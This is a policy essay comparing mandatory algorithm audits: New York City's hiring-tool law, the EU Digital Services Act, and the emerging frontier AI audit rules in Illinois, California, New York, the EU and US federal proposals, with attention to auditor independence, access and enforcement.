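Standards that evaluators write for themselves bind only the evaluators who adopt them, but a law can bind both evaluators and developers. New York City already requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union requires them of large online platforms. The results are useful evidence of how the newer rules for frontier developers might turn out.

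### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city set no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

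For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may believe its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

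Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold poor results because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

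A later and larger collection, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), was less flattering to employers. It includes all 116 audits the researchers could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers therefore publish some bad results, but nobody knows how many they withhold. The 116 audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

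Many of the audits were poor. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results did not measure how the tool treats anyone. A more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that some applicants had not stated their race or sex. The auditors left these applicants out of the ratios.

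Suppose that, in the example above, another 100 applicants had not given their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have passed 40 of 200 women, and the ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If it passed them all, the ratio would be 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. The published 0.8 is compatible with any ratio in between. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for audits that some vendors advertised as proof of fairness.

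Part of the problem is that the city told auditors what to report but little about how to find it out. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is an obstacle because most employers lease their tools from a vendor. The law binds the employer, who usually cannot show the auditor the vendor's training data.

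Enforcement was weak even where the evidence was public. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

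The law did some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, and other employers presumably measured theirs for the first time. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, which was its purpose.

### Europe's platform audits

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, rather than the companies, decides which platforms and search engines are covered. It designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The act's rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The platform may remove confidential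 passages from the published report, but regulators receive the full text. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations.

The first reports came out in late November 2024, and many contained negative conclusions about particular duties, a better result than New York's. The main criticism is that the act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, without defining how much reduction is enough. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and without an outside standard the auditor has little else to work from. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar, has also warned that audits push platforms to focus on what can be counted. For example, it is easier to check how fast a platform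 answers complaints about deleted posts than whether it answers them well.

The first penalty, a €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, did not result from the audits either. The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any audit report existed.

### The rules for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier developers in much the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each state makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an annual third-party audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with its AI Act.

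| | EU code of practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Essentially as in Illinois | Essentially as in Illinois |
| Outside scrutiny | External evaluation of each model's systemic risks, with two exemptions | Annual audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, from 2028 | None required; the framework must describe any use of third parties | None required; similar disclosure |
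| Access | "Appropriate" access; 20 business days is enough for most evaluations | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No rule | No rule |
| Independence | Evaluators must be independent; the company appoints them | No financial interest on either side; no pay that depends on results; the company appoints and pays | No rule | No rule |
| Publication | Full report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Summary and redacted audit report within 30 days | Framework, and a report on each new model that states how far outsiders were involved | Similar to California |
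| Penalty | None under the code itself; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, a developer could comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluator.

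### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its thresholds for computing power and revenue give companies much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them than New York City's definition did. Revenue is easy to check. The state would mostly have to rely on developers to report their own computing power, but no leading company could plausibly claim to fall below the threshold.

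The audit's criteria are a bigger problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous. An auditor then checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following the framework. If the developer set a threshold far too high and tested against it, the auditor could still give it a clean report.

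Similarly, New York City sets no minimum for impact ratios, and in Europe the platforms supply the benchmarks. Illinois goes further in one respect, since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The developer may weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers this ban. An auditor would therefore have grounds to compare a company's private estimates with its public ones, as METR did with Anthropic's August Risk Report.

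The audit covers internal use of models too, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in another section of the act. An auditor would check the company's procedure for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether the company reported them.

The act grants auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff. A reluctant developer could argue that neither is a material, though an auditor could reply that both are reasonably necessary. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for model weights, but they would severely hinder an auditor trying to compare hundreds of pages of test reports.

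The independence rules would stop an auditor from holding the developer's shares. But the act does not define a "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that earns money by deploying a developer's model has one. The act does not limit how long an auditor may serve, require a waiting period for former employees or ban auditors from selling the developer other services. But the auditor must list any conflicts of interest and the names of the staff involved in the report.

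Even the state may see only part of that report. The developer redacts it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, then sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for the report itself, they are entitled only to a version "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret.

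The penalties are small. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a single audit at their second assurance level would cost, so a company that cared only about money might see little difference between paying the penalty and paying for an audit. Most developers would probably still rather pay for an audit than be known for refusing one. Only the attorney general can sue, and the act contains no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

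### Europe's code and what stands behind it

The European code, published in July 2025, applies to individual models. A signatory must test a model for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. One exemption covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. This is reasonable for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison first, which partly recreates the problem in New York City. The other exemption applies when a company has searched early, for example through a public call, and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies might use this exemption often.

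The code does not specify what "appropriate" access means for each model. The AL1 to AL3 scale is partly meant to fill that gap.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market a year before that date. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times the Illinois maximum. The act requires developers to evaluate their models, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. A company that skipped the external evaluator would break its commitment under the code, but to fine it, the Commission would still have to show that its evaluation was legally inadequate. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

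The Commission's stronger power is to examine a model itself. It can demand documents and access, appoint independent experts to test the model, and fine a company that refuses. These experts would have no obligations to the developer, so they would be more independent than anyone the code or the Illinois act provides for.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, the United States has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee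 to receive all the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Stan lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

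Each company will write the standards that its auditor will presumably apply, and will choose that auditor a month before it has to finalize the standards. An auditor hired before the standards are final could help improve them, but would then be judging its own advice.

The accord also does not specify who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is correct. The words "auditor or evaluator" are loose enough that a company might count a narrow test of one model, or an existing arrangement, as compliance. Evaluators have written their own minimum conditions in AEF-1, but the six companies are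 not obliged to use them.

### Federal access before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate framework that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation would be voluntary. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists less burdensome regulation among the order's goals.

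The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

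The government has kept the framework secret. A coalition letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urged the president to release it. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret, but hardly any to hide which models the government reviews or what happens when one does badly. Without those facts, a reader cannot tell what a completed federal review is worth. A company could mention one in its publicity, and nobody outside would know how long the reviewers had spent on the model.

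### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace these arrangements with law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

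*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. None of the three had become law by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The federal proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The companies could not revoke those evaluators' positions, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's.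 Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it immediately, Illinois would have its first audits under way before the federal evaluators arrived.

A federal law could also displace the Illinois audit. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead if the state finds the rule at least substantially equivalent. One condition is that the rule requires independent audits, so the White House accord could hardly qualify, since it imposes no requirements.

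### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois requires developers to hire competent auditors who follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for frontier AI. Other states have started to address this problem. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws of 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures and views them favorably.

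A register would let a state remove an auditor who certified random numbers. It could also do harm if officials read "AI audit" broadly, because unregistered academics and journalists have found many of the worst faults in AI systems.

### Whether to wait for better standards

Regulating AI too early may lock in bad methods, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma and defends California's way of handling it. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies verify the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. The report accepts that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate those claims. This gap is considerable because, without audits, the state has to rely mostly on incident reports and whistleblowers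 to verify them.

New York City's experience provides some good evidence for waiting to mandate audits. Its audits of hiring software used a crude measure, and some were nearly worthless, but vendors still cited them as proof of fairness. Frontier models are much harder to assess, and tests for them can go out of date within months, as METR's did. A mandate could also require more audits than the small number of qualified auditors can carry out.

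But most of what went wrong in New York came from how the city designed and enforced the law, not from immature science. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them, kept no central collection of reports, gave employers more reason to stay silent than to report honestly, and missed faults that the Comptroller's staff could see in the same documents. Waiting would not have fixed these problems. The city twice postponed the law, which it had passed in 2021, and the rules were still vague when it took effect.

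Demand also seems to create auditors. By late 2024, 11 firms had produced bias audits under New York's law, even though hardly anyone enforced it. The audits' uneven quality is a reason to inspect auditors, but a regulator can only do that once auditors have work.

Delay also does more harm here than it did with hiring tools. At the pace of its last two Mythos releases, Anthropic would release about six more versions before the first Illinois audit could begin, although its pause in training may slow that pace.

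Illinois passed its mandate in 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. This is better than an immediate mandate or none, because auditors and developers know the date and can prepare. Delay makes sense for specific tests and danger thresholds, which lawmakers should leave to a body that can revise them quickly, but there is little reason to delay the other rules. Lawmakers already know how to write three of them. The European Union forbids auditors of online platforms from selling other services to their clients and gives regulators the full report. Gerchick and colleagues, who spent hundreds of hours searching for New York's reports, recommend keeping every report in one public place. Illinois could add all three rules before 2028. As the act stands, the state's first report recommending changes to it is not due until January 2029, a year after the audits begin.
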